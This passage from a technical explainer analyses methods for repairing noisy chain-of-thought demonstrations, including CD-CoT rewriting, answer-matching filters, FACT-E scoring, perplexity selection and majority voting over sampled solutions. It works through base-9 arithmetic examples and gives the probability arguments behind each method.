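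Masking scored lower with clean demonstrations (54.0%) than with most of the noisy ones. The model rewrote even clean rationales, which could introduce mistakes. In one example, Francisco is the brother of Lynn's son's father. The recorded answer is "brother", which is right if Lynn is the father, but the model assumed in its new rationale that Lynn was the mother and concluded "brother-in-law".

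On the symbolic tasks, the model also often returned only the final answer, but it needed the explanation to solve them. Accuracy with masking fell to about 10% on the equal-length task, close to the 8.8% without demonstrations, and to almost zero on the longer one. The rationales explained how to translate an artificial language, and GPT-3.5 could not recover the rules from the answers alone. Removing the rationales is worth testing, as suggested in the previous section, but whether it works depends on what the model has already learned.

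### The theoretical argument

Zhou and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation of why noise hurts and rewriting helps. They build on a 2021 theory by Xie and colleagues, which treats in-context learning as inference about a hidden concept. The model is trained on text that follows many different concepts, such as addition in base 10 or base 9. Given a prompt, it infers which concept most likely produced the demonstrations and answers accordingly.

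Suppose a correct base-9 step is 20 times as likely under the base-9 concept as under the base-10 one. Two such steps favour base 9 by 400 to 1. A stray step such as 14 + 8 = 22 favours base 10, because it follows ordinary addition. If each stray step is 10 times as likely under base 10, two of them reduce the odds to 4 to 1. The model would still favour base 9, but with much less certainty.

The theory calls the right concept distinguishable if the demonstrations provide enough evidence against every wrong one. With θ* for the right concept and θ for a wrong one, the condition for noisy demonstrations is:

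Σ KLᵢ(θ*‖θ) > ε(θ) + ξ(θ, δ)

The left side measures the evidence as a sum over all k tokens of a demonstration. Each term KLᵢ, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average difference between the two concepts' predictions for the i-th token. The right side measures how far the prompt departs from the model's training text. The term ε(θ) is present even with clean demonstrations, and noise adds ξ(θ, δ), which grows in proportion to δ, the noisy share of the demonstration.

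When the condition fails, the model may infer the wrong concept. The paper bounds how far the error rate can exceed the lowest achievable rate in that case. This bound rises with ε(θ) + ξ(θ, δ) and falls as the demonstrations get longer, roughly in proportion to 1/(k − 1). According to Zhou and colleagues, rewriting lowers the bound because the model generates the new rationale from its own learned distribution, so the text is closer to its training data.

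The argument depends on strong simplifications. It assumes that training text comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process driven by unobserved states, and that all the demonstrations share one concept. It also assumes greedy decoding and an unlimited number of demonstrations, while the experiments used sampling and three demonstrations. The proportional effect of noise is another assumption, and a higher upper limit on the error rate doesn't prove that the actual rate rises.

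This argument does not depend on the clean demonstration. It would also support Self-Polish, which has the model rewrite demonstrations in its own words too, but Self-Polish lowered base-9 accuracy by 20 points when the demonstrations were clean. The theory gives a reason why noise might hurt, but only the experiments support using a clean demonstration.

### Letting the model write the clean demonstration

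Zhou and colleagues also tested a version in which no person writes the clean demonstration. They had GPT-3.5 answer one fixed question many times without demonstrations and kept a solution that ended in the correct answer. The remaining steps of CD-CoT then used that solution as the clean demonstration. They call this variant self-supervised, but it still requires knowing the correct answer to the question.

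GPT-3.5 needed many attempts to produce even one such solution. In base 9, its first 20 attempts were all wrong, and only two of 50 were right. On the equal-length symbolic task, the researchers had to allow 100 attempts to get a correct one. The table compares the results.

| Task and noise | No defence | Model-written clean demonstration | Human-written clean demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 9, medium irrelevant | 30.3 | 47.0 | 60.7 |
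| Base 9, medium inaccurate | 10.1 | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| Symbolic, easy irrelevant | 28.1 | 33.0 | 44.7 |
| Symbolic, easy inaccurate | 29.1 | 32.0 | 42.6 |

The variant achieved about two thirds of the full gain in base 9 (an average of 26.8 points, compared with 39.5) but only about a quarter on the symbolic task (3.9 compared with 15.1). These gains include the effect of voting. One likely weakness is that the selection checks only the answer, so the chosen rationale may itself be noisy. When a model succeeds twice in 50 attempts, one of those successes may well be a coincidence.

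A newer model may need far fewer attempts, but if it can usually solve the task unaided, it may not need demonstrations at all. For tasks it solves only some of the time, an operator can have a model draft the clean demonstration and ask a person to correct it. This takes less work than writing one from scratch, and the person can catch bad steps that an answer check would miss.

### Choosing the clean demonstration

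Because Zhou and colleagues kept one clean demonstration fixed for each dataset, their results don't show how much depends on the choice. Some requirements follow from what the demonstration has to do:

- It should use the same method as the noisy demonstrations, and the same layout and answer format.
- It should include the difficult parts of the method. For addition, 47 + 58 is a good choice because both columns carry. A sum without a carry would give the model nothing to compare a faulty carry with.
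- Its rationale should contain no asides, since the model may take them as part of the pattern and keep similar ones in the rewrites.
- A person who knows the task should check every step.

The last point matters twice over, because the model sees the clean demonstration again while answering the new question.

A clean demonstration from the wrong task could mislead the model. Suppose the operator uses a base-11 sum to repair base-9 demonstrations. For 86 + 57, a model that follows the base-11 method gets 13 mod 11 = 2 and 14 mod 11 = 3, so it answers 132. The recorded answer is 154, so the filter would drop this rewrite. But 42 + 35 requires no carrying, so the answer is 77 in both bases. A rewrite that explains this sum in base 11 would pass the filter and teach the wrong method.

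If a pool contains several types of question, the operator should first sort the questions by type and prepare a clean demonstration for each type. This is manageable for base-9 and base-11 sums. If nearly every question needs its own method, the manual work may cancel out the advantage of an automatic repair.

### Faults to look for in the rewrites

Even with a suitable clean demonstration, a rewrite can lose something useful. One of GPT-3.5's rewrites for 26 + 85 left out the sentence about the leading digit, although the answer, 122, has one. On family relations, CD-CoT reduced the whole rationale about Cindy to "Cindy is Pamela's aunt", much as masking had done. A program can flag such cases by comparing the length of each rewrite with the original, but removing noise should also shorten a rationale, so a person has to check what was removed.

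A rewrite can also switch to a different valid method. For 86 + 57, a model could convert both numbers to base 10, giving 78 and 52, add them to get 130, and convert the result back to 154. Every step is right, but the demonstrations now show two methods. The request for consistency with the first example is meant to prevent this. If rewrites still change the method often, the operator can name the required method in the prompt.

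Added errors are harder to spot because the rest of the rationale may look tidy. For arithmetic, a program can recompute each equation if it knows the base. For other tasks, a person can compare a sample of rewrites with the originals and look for new steps. Weaker models need closer checking because Mixtral 8x7B and Llama2-70B gained less from CD-CoT and sometimes did worse with it. An operator who has to use a weak model for the final answers can still use a stronger one for the rewriting.

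The prompt contains the recorded answer, so the model can copy 154 to the end of a rationale whose steps lead to a different answer. This makes the mismatch more likely to go unnoticed.

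## Keeping only the rewrites whose answers agree

After rewriting, CD-CoT discards every rewrite whose answer differs from the one recorded for its demonstration. A program can do this by comparing text, so the step needs no further model calls. Zhou and colleagues added this filter because rewrites may still contain noise. But a noisy rewrite can still end in the recorded answer, so the filter misses many flaws.

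### The rule and its fallback

The procedure starts with K noisy demonstrations and N rewrites of each, and it ends with M contexts:

1. Compare the final answer of each rewrite with the answer recorded for its demonstration.
2. Put the matching rewrites in a pool for that demonstration and discard the others.
3. If none of the N rewrites matches, pick one of them at random and use it as the whole pool.
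4. Draw one rewrite at random from each pool and join them into a context. Repeat this until there are M contexts.

Zhou and colleagues normally used three demonstrations, five rewrites of each and two contexts. Suppose the five rewrites of 86 + 57 end in 154, 154, 143, 154 and 184. The recorded answer is 154, so the three rewrites that end in 154 stay in the pool, and each context includes one of them.

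The paper's pseudocode differs slightly from this description. It draws M rewrites from each pool at once and has no rule for a pool with fewer than M. In step 4, by contrast, the same rewrite can appear in both contexts. This happens one time in five when a pool has five rewrites. It always happens when a pool has only one, and any flaw in that rewrite is then in the context for every reasoning sample. An implementation can avoid unnecessary repeats by drawing different rewrites whenever the pool has enough.

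The fallback in step 3 is risky because it selects a rewrite that has just failed the test. The prompt includes the rewrite's own answer, so if the recorded answer is right, the prompt now contains a demonstration with a wrong answer. If each rewrite matches independently with probability q, which depends on the model, all five fail with probability (1 − q)^5, or 3% when q is 0.5 and 33% when q is 0.2. It is safer to generate more rewrites or leave the demonstration out, since the context still includes the clean demonstration.

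The program that compares answers should treat "154", "154." and a boxed 154 as the same, or it will discard good rewrites and use the fallback more often. It should check only the rewrite's final answer against the recorded one, because a rewrite could mention 154 along the way and conclude with 184. In the symbolic tasks, the answer is a whole sequence of actions, so one missing turn makes it wrong.

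### What a match proves

A rewrite can match the recorded answer even if its steps are wrong. On NoRa, even the original noisy demonstrations would pass, because Zhou and colleagues kept the answers correct when they inserted the noise. In one demonstration, the question is how Chris is related to Frances if he is her husband's son's son. The rationale includes the false statements that a grandson's daughter is a brother and that a grandson's mother is a grandfather, but the final answer, "grandson", is correct.

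If the model returned this demonstration unchanged, the filter would accept it, so only the rewriting step can remove NoRa's noise. The filter can catch only new mistakes that the model makes while rewriting and that change the final answer.

It may miss some of those too, because the model can copy the recorded answer from the rewriting prompt. NoRa's demonstrations usually include that answer twice, at the end of the rationale and again on its own.

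The masking method from the previous section produced a rewrite of 86 + 57 with this kind of mismatch:

| Part of the sum | What the rewrite contains | Resulting digit |
|---|---|---|
| Right column | 6 + 7 = 13, and 13 mod 9 = 4, carry 1 | 4 |
| Left column | 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, and 14 mod 9 = 8, carry 1 | 8 |
| Leading digit | The carry | 1 |

These steps lead to 184, but the rewrite gives the answer as 154. The error is in the left column, where 14 mod 9 should be 5. CD-CoT's own rewrite of the same demonstration was correct, so its filter did not fail here. But the filter would have accepted the masked version, and a model that imitated that version could get the remainders wrong in a new sum.

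For arithmetic, a program can catch the mismatch by collecting the digits from the steps and comparing the result with the stated answer. For other tasks, the operator can remove the conclusion and ask a model to finish the rationale from the remaining steps. This is less reliable because the model may correct the faulty step and still reach 154.

The masked version also contains the stray 9 + 8 = 17. Neither check would catch it, because no digit of the answer depends on it. To find such a step, a person or program has to check each equation separately.

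### How much a match should raise confidence

Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted rewrites that are sound. Let s be the share of all rewrites that are sound, a the probability that a sound rewrite matches, and b the probability that a flawed one matches. Then:

P(sound | match) = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Take some invented numbers. Suppose 60% of the rewrites are sound, and these match 95% of the time, with the rest lost to formatting problems or slips in the final line. Flawed rewrites match 80% of the time because the model can see the answer. Now suppose that hiding the answer lowers this last figure to 20% and changes nothing else. For 100 rewrites, the results are:

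| | Sound | Flawed | Share of accepted rewrites that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 60 | 40 | |
| Accepted, answer displayed | 57 | 32 | 57 / 89 = 64% |
| Accepted, answer hidden | 57 | 8 | 57 / 65 = 88% |

When the answer is displayed, the filter raises the share of sound rewrites only from 60% to 64%, because sound and flawed rewrites match it almost equally often. A match is much more informative when the answer is hidden.

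The difference grows when a context contains several rewrites. If a context has three rewrites and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three are sound is 22% without a filter, 26% with a filter when the answer is displayed, and 67% with a filter when it is hidden.

#### What hiding the answer would cost

To hide the answer, the operator has to remove it from both the answer line and the end of the noisy rationale. The instruction also needs a small change because it describes the second example as having a correct answer. The clean demonstration can keep its answer.

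Hiding the answer leaves fewer rewrites to choose from. In the invented example, the average number left falls from about 4.5 to 3.3, and the chance that all five fail rises to only 0.5%.

The bigger risk is that the model writes fewer sound rationales when it can't see the answer. In this example, hiding the answer still gives a better pool if at least 27% of the rewrites are sound, but below that, showing it works better. A weak model on an unfamiliar task could fall below 27%, which the operator can check by trying both versions on a small sample.

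Hiding the answer also doesn't help the filter catch flaws that leave the result unchanged. A rewrite that keeps 13 + 8 = 21 but otherwise follows the right steps will reach 154 without being shown it. If all the flawed rewrites were like this, they would match as often as the sound ones, and the filter would leave the share at 60%. The match rate for flawed rewrites would fall to 20% only if most of the flaws changed the result.

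An operator can replace the invented numbers with real ones by checking perhaps 100 rewrites by hand, judging the steps in each before seeing whether it passed the filter. If the steps are sound about as often in accepted rewrites as in rejected ones, the filter is doing little to select sound reasoning.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the recorded answer is right. If it is wrong, as with 143 for 86 + 57 in base 9, the filter keeps the rewrites that repeat it. Some of these will add in base 10 from start to finish, which teaches the wrong method. Others may have correct base-9 steps but end with 143, which contradicts those steps.

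Suppose that 70% of the rewrites reach 154 in spite of the record and 30% end in 143. Without a filter, a randomly chosen rewrite would be right 70% of the time. With the filter, the demonstration in the context is right only if all five rewrites reach 154, so that none matches the record and the fallback picks one of them. This happens with probability 0.7^5, or 17%. The filter does considerable harm in this case, and only the fallback limits it.

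The number of matches can help find such errors. In the earlier example with a correct record and the answer displayed, 89% of rewrites matched. If the rewrites are independent, two or fewer out of five would match only about 1% of the time. With the wrong record and a match rate of 30%, two or fewer would match 84% of the time. An operator could ask a person to check any demonstration with two or fewer matches. An error is more likely when the rejected rewrites agree with one another, for example if four of the five end in 154.

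These rates are also invented, and more errors would go undetected if the model relied more on the displayed answer. Hiding the answer should make the warning more reliable. The operator can also have the model solve the question with only the clean demonstration as a guide, then compare its answer with the record.

#### Selecting demonstrations by perplexity

Another way to look for wrong records uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is:

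perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. A wrong answer is often less expected than the right one, so it tends to raise the perplexity of its demonstration.

A demonstration's raw perplexity also depends on its subject and wording, since a correct answer about a rare disease may contain many improbable words. A fairer test compares each demonstration's perplexity with that of the most similar ones in the pool. If it is among the highest in that group, the operator can replace the demonstration with a neighbour that has a lower perplexity. This assumes that most of the neighbours are correct.

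The method also relies on the model already having some ability to find the right answer, so it is a poor choice for base-9 sums with a model like GPT-3.5, which solved only 7.2% of them without demonstrations. If the model adds in base 10, it may give the wrong answer, 143, a probability of 0.6 and the right answer, 154, a probability of 0.1. Their perplexities are then 1.7 and 10, so the method would favor the wrong one. Measuring perplexity with the clean demonstration in the prompt might correct this.

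Perplexity is less useful for finding noisy rationales because noisy text can still look ordinary. A sentence about the Earth's five oceans states a familiar fact in common words, and 5 + 9 = 14 is probable under a model trained mostly on base-10 arithmetic. Measuring perplexity also requires token probabilities, which not every model provider offers.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

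FACT-E, Sun and colleagues' method for judging rationales, evaluates the steps as well as the answer. It calculates two scores between 0 and 1 and multiplies them.

To produce the consistency score, C, the model is given the question, rationale and answer and judges whether the rationale supports the answer. When filtering demonstrations, FACT-E uses the probability of the recorded answer given the question and rationale. It drops any demonstration with a score of zero.

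The faithfulness score, F, measures whether the steps follow from one another. It comes from the test described earlier, in which the model chooses between the original ending of a rationale and one with a deliberate error. That error can be:

- a wrong operation
- a confusion between two concepts
- a rule stretched too far
- steps in the wrong order
- a contradiction of something established earlier

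A rationale with L steps has L − 1 places where FACT-E can cut it into a beginning and an ending. With a set E of error types, the full score is:

F = (1 / (|E| × (L − 1))) × (number of comparisons the original wins)

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the side DE of a right-angled triangle with sin D = 0.7 and EF = 7. The original ending sets sin D equal to EF divided by the hypotenuse DF, so DF is 10 and DE is √51. The altered ending uses DE as the hypotenuse, which gives DE = 10. A model that can use the sine correctly should prefer the original ending.

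FACT-E keeps a demonstration if C × F reaches a threshold, which the operator sets using separate validation questions. For example, if C is 0.9 and the original ending wins two of three comparisons, C × F is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would exclude the demonstration.

#### What the comparison can detect

Sun and colleagues chose a comparison because models tend to rate their own writing too highly. If the same model wrote both endings, and both follow the same opening, style should matter less and reasoning more. This argument fits CD-CoT's rewrites better than NoRa's original rationales, because a benchmark supplied those rationales and the model wrote only the altered endings.

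FACT-E can distinguish between solutions with the same correct answer. On a question about 1 raised to an enormous power, a solution that included the irrelevant remark that any number to the power of 0 is 1 scored only 0.596. Two other solutions correctly converted the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. The one that needlessly adjusted an angle already in the right range scored 0.599, while the other scored 0.800. CD-CoT's filter would accept all of these solutions.

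The method can miss errors that come before the cut, because they appear in both options and so can't favour either one. The first step always comes before the cut, so an error there never affects the comparison directly. In the noisy rationale for 86 + 57 with two stray steps, 9 + 8 = 17 is the second of ten steps, so it comes after the cut only when the cut immediately follows the first step. The lighter version of FACT-E tests three of the nine possible cuts, chosen at random, so it has a one-in-three chance of including that one.

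Even then, the original ending may score higher, because it contains one stray step that affects nothing, while its competitor contains a deliberate error. A rationale with a good score is better than a damaged version but may still contain noise. The prompt for judging consistency also displays the answer, so a model that relies more on the last line than on the steps could approve the 184/154 rationale.

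#### Results on NoRa and elsewhere

Sun and colleagues tested FACT-E on NoRa's arithmetic and family-relations tasks, with one to three or one to five noisy rationales in each prompt. They compared it with methods including self-consistency, masking and Self-Polish. On family relations, FACT-E had the highest accuracy with Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-4o-mini, it had the highest accuracy on arithmetic but did slightly less well on family relations.

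They did not include CD-CoT, so the results don't show whether removing suspect demonstrations works better than repairing them. If every demonstration is noisy, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests, removing them with a strict threshold leaves the model no examples to learn from.

In another experiment, they used FACT-E to choose five model-written solutions as demonstrations. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 49.6% with standard demonstrations to 63.4%. The other three models' accuracy changed much less across three tests, from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 2.7. With about 500 questions per test, some of those differences could be due to chance.

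CD-CoT picks at random among the rewrites that pass its filter, but an operator could use FACT-E to choose among them instead. Sun and colleagues report that the lighter version of FACT-E takes seven model requests with three cuts and one type of error. If each rewrite needs seven, scoring 15 of them takes 105 requests. For a fixed set of demonstrations, this needs to be done only once. If a program retrieves new demonstrations for every question, the scoring could be too slow and expensive.

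### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

Even a perfect check of the reasoning and answer wouldn't guarantee a useful demonstration. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited the questions in demonstrations while keeping the answers correct. The edited demonstrations often lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, especially for small models.

Their first test used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that a model has to label positive or negative. In one example, the researchers edited a sentence that called a film wonderful to say that one can't call it wonderful, and changed the label from positive to negative to match. Each prompt had 32 demonstrations and an explicit instruction to do sentiment analysis.

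Replacing all 32 with edited versions reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 96.4% to 56.9%, not far above guessing, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 98.2% to 66.0%. Accuracy hardly changed for the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, which are much newer.

Qiu and colleagues also replaced demonstrations with neutral statements, such as one about the sun rising in the east, to test whether the models had lost track of the task. Performance fell only slightly. It fell further with the edited reviews, even though these were valid examples of the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the edits made reversals of meaning prominent in the prompt, so the models began to apply the same pattern to ordinary sentences.

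#### Longer reasoning problems

The second test is closer to the problem of noisy rationales. It used ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles, with eight demonstrations per prompt. The researchers added distracting facts to the questions and shuffled the order of the premises, but left the rationales and answers unchanged. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the hardest puzzles.

| Model | No demonstrations | Clean | All eight edited |
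|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with the edited demonstrations than with none. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-14B lost part of the benefit of the clean demonstrations but still did far better than with none. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B scored highest with no demonstrations, which is another reason to include a run without them in the comparison described earlier.

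A third test added irrelevant numbers to school mathematics problems, such as the weight of some marbles when the question was how many there were. On the harder problems, only the smallest Llama 2 model, the 7B, clearly lost accuracy. On the simpler problems, both the 7B and 70B models clearly lost accuracy, so larger models were not always more robust.

These edits changed the questions rather than the rationales, so the results don't measure how much harm a noisy rationale does. But they show that answer agreement and sound steps are not enough if the demonstrations differ from the questions the model will answer. Similarity scores may not detect this difference. On SST-2, the average cosine similarity between an original sentence and its edited version was 0.92, where the maximum is 1, and a retrieval program would choose much the same demonstrations from either set.

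#### Measuring whether a demonstration helps

Qiu and colleagues define the usefulness of a demonstration by its effect on the error rate:

usefulness of demonstration i = error rate without i − error rate with i

The value is positive if the demonstration helps and negative if it does harm. For example, if the model gets 30% of the test questions wrong with all the demonstrations and 26% wrong without the second one, the second has a usefulness of −4 points. The value applies only to that model, that set of demonstrations and that kind of question.

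An operator can calculate this by running the test questions once with all the demonstrations, then once with each demonstration left out. With three demonstrations and 300 questions, that takes 1,200 answers. Small differences may be due to chance, so the operator should count the questions on which the two runs being compared disagree, as in the earlier comparison of clean and suspect demonstrations.

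The position of the edited demonstrations can affect the result. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 28 of the 32 film-review demonstrations, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% with the edited ones last and 72.9% with them in random places. Qwen2.5-3B did better with them last, scoring 98.9% compared with 93.1% in random places. The operator should therefore use one fixed order during the test and afterwards.

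CD-CoT can't repair a demonstration that does harm because its question is unlike the new ones. It rewrites the rationale but not the question, so the operator has to choose a different demonstration.

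## Sampling several solutions and voting

CD-CoT answers the new question in its last two steps, sampling and voting. These steps can produce a correct answer more reliably, but if most of the solutions contain the same mistake, voting makes the wrong answer even more likely.

### From the rewrites to one answer

The procedure is:

1. Build M contexts, each with one rewrite of every noisy demonstration.
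2. Add the clean demonstration after the rewrites in each context, followed by the new question.
3. Draw D reasoning samples in total, divided among the contexts.
4. Read the final answer from each sample and return the most frequent one.

In their main tests, Zhou and colleagues used two contexts and five samples, two from one context and three from the other. With three noisy demonstrations, each context therefore had four worked examples. If a₁ to a_D are the sampled answers, the result is the answer a with the highest count:

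result = argmaxₐ Σ 1[aᵢ = a]

The term 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if sample i gave the answer a, and 0 otherwise.

For 62 + 58 in base 9, the right column is 2 + 8 = 10 in base 10, which leaves 1 and carries 1. The left column is 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, which leaves 3 and carries 1, so the answer is 131. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 56 + 53 = 109, which is 131 in base 9. A model that slips into base 10 gets 120, and one that forgets the first carry gets 121. Five samples might look like this:

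| Context | Final answer | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| First | 131 | Added correctly |
| First | 120 | Added in base 10 |
| Second | 131 | Added correctly |
| Second | 121 | Forgot the first carry |
| Second | 131 | Added correctly |

The right answer wins with three votes because the two mistakes led to different answers. But suppose the second context contains a rewrite that adds in base 10. Its three samples could all end in 120 and outvote two correct samples from the first context. Splitting the demonstrations into groups, one for each context, can limit such damage.

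The paper's pseudocode has two mistakes that an implementation needs to fix. It stores the answers in a set, which in most programming languages would keep only one copy of 131 and lose the count, so the program should use a list. It also uses the last context's number of samples for every context, so a 2 + 3 split would produce six samples instead of five.

Every vote counts equally. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its solution. With Google's PaLM, equal votes scored 74.4% on GSM8K. Weighting by length-adjusted probability scored about the same, 74.1%, because the adjusted probabilities were similar for nearly all solutions. Weighting by unadjusted probability scored only 59.9%. A solution's unadjusted probability shrinks with each token, so a short solution can outweigh several longer ones.

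### The chance that the majority is right

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and each sample independently gives the right one with probability p. For an odd number of samples, the vote is right when more than half of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(D, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(D − k), for k from (D + 1)/2 to D

Here C(D, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the D samples are right. With five samples and p = 0.6, the chances of three, four and five right answers are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 68%. The table shows how this total changes with more samples.

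| Samples | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting helps if each sample is more likely to be right than wrong, and does equal harm if each is more likely to be wrong. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions.

Close votes add little. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right once the votes are known:

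P(right | margin d) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

The margin d is the difference between the two vote counts. For p = 0.6, 58% of votes split 3–2, and the majority answer in those votes is right 60% of the time, the same as a single sample. The majority answer is right 77% of the time in a 4–1 vote and 88% in a 5–0 vote. But the operator does not know p for a given question. If p were 0.4, the answer chosen by a 5–0 vote would be right only 12% of the time.

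### When wrong answers differ

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose each sample for 62 + 58 has a 40% chance of ending in 131. If every other sample ends in 120, the vote is right 32% of the time with five samples. If the wrong samples are instead spread evenly over twelve answers, at 5% each, and ties are broken at random, the vote is right about 65% of the time.

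This is why Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, that wrong solutions rarely reach the same answer, matters. It is also why an operator shouldn't score each sample as right or wrong and then apply the two-answer formula. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) warns that merging all wrong answers into one group can change which questions appear contested.

As the number of independent samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right. If the answer 120 has a probability of 45% and 131 has 35%, extra samples make 120 more likely to win. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, conclude that voting accuracy levels off at the share of questions whose most probable answer is right. More samples also make it more likely that at least one is correct, but voting doesn't identify which one.

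A test score can even fall as the number of samples rises. Suppose that every question in a test has two possible answers, and that p = 0.95 for half the questions and p = 0.4 for the other half. Accuracy is 67.5% with one sample and 65.8% with five, and it approaches 50% as more samples are added. So the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that accuracy always improves with more samples is not true in general.

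Real test questions also differ in how often a model answers them correctly. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, LaMDA judged whether a coin was still heads up after several flips. Its accuracy was 72.4% with greedy decoding and 73.5% with a vote over 40 samples. If every sample had had an independent 72% chance of being right on every question, the vote would have been right over 99% of the time. LaMDA must therefore have been mostly right on some questions and mostly wrong on others.

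### Votes that share a context

Samples from the same context share its demonstrations, so a misleading one can affect them all. To measure this, count each right vote as 1 and each wrong vote as 0. Each vote has a variance of p(1 − p), and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the share of right votes is then:

Var = p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/D]

The second term in the brackets is the sampling noise, which shrinks as D grows. The first term doesn't depend on D, so it remains however many samples the operator draws. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for several agents voting together, and Bay and Yearick use one for repeated samples from one model. They express the result as an effective number of independent samples:

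effective samples = D / (1 + (D − 1)ρ)

This number cannot exceed 1/ρ. It measures how precisely the samples estimate the share of right answers, not how often the vote is correct.

The correlation needs some care. Once the question and the context are fixed, the samples are independent draws from the same probabilities. They are correlated only from the point of view of someone who does not know how good the context is. If the first sample is right, the context is probably good, so the second is more likely to be right too. Bay and Yearick make this argument about problems of differing difficulty, and it applies equally to contexts of differing quality. If p_c is the probability of a right answer with context c, then:

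ρ = Var(p_c) / (p(1 − p))

#### What another context can add

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time with half of the contexts an operator could build, and 40% of the time with the other half. Its average accuracy is 60%, and ρ is 0.04/0.24, or one sixth. Five samples from one context are then equivalent to three independent ones, 50 are equivalent to about five and a half, and no number of samples is equivalent to more than six.

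The table shows how often the vote is right if the question has two possible answers. The last column assumes a very large number of samples, divided equally among the contexts.

| Contexts | Five samples | Very many samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 2, with 2 + 3 samples | 66% | 75% |
| 5, with one sample each | 68% | 81% |

With one context and many samples, the vote is right exactly when the context is good. A second context gives the operator another chance to get a good one, which in this example can outweigh a bad one. The first term in the variance falls from ρ to ρ/M with M equally used contexts, and to 0.52ρ with the 2 + 3 split.

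Using a new context for each sample only helps if the average context favours the right answer. Suppose half the contexts were right 60% of the time and the other half 20%. With many samples, voting within a single context would still give the right answer about half the time, but voting across new contexts would almost always give a wrong one. Changing contexts also doesn't help if they all have the same flaw, which can happen when they use similar rewrites of the same demonstrations. CD-CoT's contexts also share the same clean demonstration, so an error in it would affect every vote.

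#### Evidence from tests

Zhou and colleagues split the same five samples among one, two, three or five contexts, with and without the clean demonstration. The table shows GPT-3.5's average accuracy on the base-9, equal-length symbolic and family-relations tasks, at medium levels of irrelevant and inaccurate noise.

| Contexts | Samples from each | With the clean demonstration | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
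| 1 | 5 | 49.3% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 2 + 3 | 51.3% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 1 + 2 + 2 | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| 5 | 1 each | 50.1% | 46.6% |

The number of contexts made little difference, and much of that difference could be due to chance. Rewrites of the same demonstration may have been too similar for the contexts to vary much. The method uses two contexts because each extra one requires more computation.

The clean demonstration mattered more. Leaving it out lowered accuracy on the base-9 and symbolic tasks by 3 to 11 points. But on the family relations task with inaccurate noise, accuracy was 2 to 5 points higher without it, so an operator should test both versions.

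Varying the prompt added little in Wang and colleagues' experiments too. With PaLM on GSM8K, voting over 40 samples from one prompt scored 74.4%. Sampling with 40 different sets of demonstrations raised this to 75.4%, while shuffling the order of the demonstrations instead lowered it to 73.8%. With varied demonstrations but greedy decoding, the vote reached only 58.9%, compared with 56.5% for a single greedy answer. The prompts were not deliberately noisy, so there may have been few bad ones to outvote.

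They also tested voting with damaged rationales, replacing the numbers in the demonstrations' steps with random ones but keeping the final answers. With greedy decoding, this lowered LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 14.9%. Voting over 40 sampled solutions raised accuracy to 23.4% with the damaged demonstrations and 27.7% with the originals. Voting more than made up for the loss, but the gap between damaged and correct demonstrations grew from 2.2 to 4.3 points.

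On NoRa, voting alone helped much less against severe noise. Voting over five solutions raised GPT-3.5's base-9 accuracy from 46.4% to 61.5% with clean demonstrations, but only from 6.0% to 7.5% with hard inaccurate noise.

### Choosing the temperature

A higher temperature gives the vote more varied solutions, but it can also make each one less accurate. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on NoRa without CD-CoT, first with single answers at five temperatures and then with five votes at a temperature of 1.

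| Task and demonstrations | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | Five votes at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 9, clean | 61.0 | 60.9 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 46.4 | 61.5 |
| Base 9, easy inaccurate | 29.7 | 28.0 | 27.2 | 26.6 | 21.7 | 32.7 |
| Base 9, hard inaccurate | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Base 11, clean | 34.0 | 33.8 | 31.6 | 29.8 | 23.9 | 33.7 |
| Base 11, easy irrelevant | 21.7 | 23.1 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 19.1 | 25.3 |
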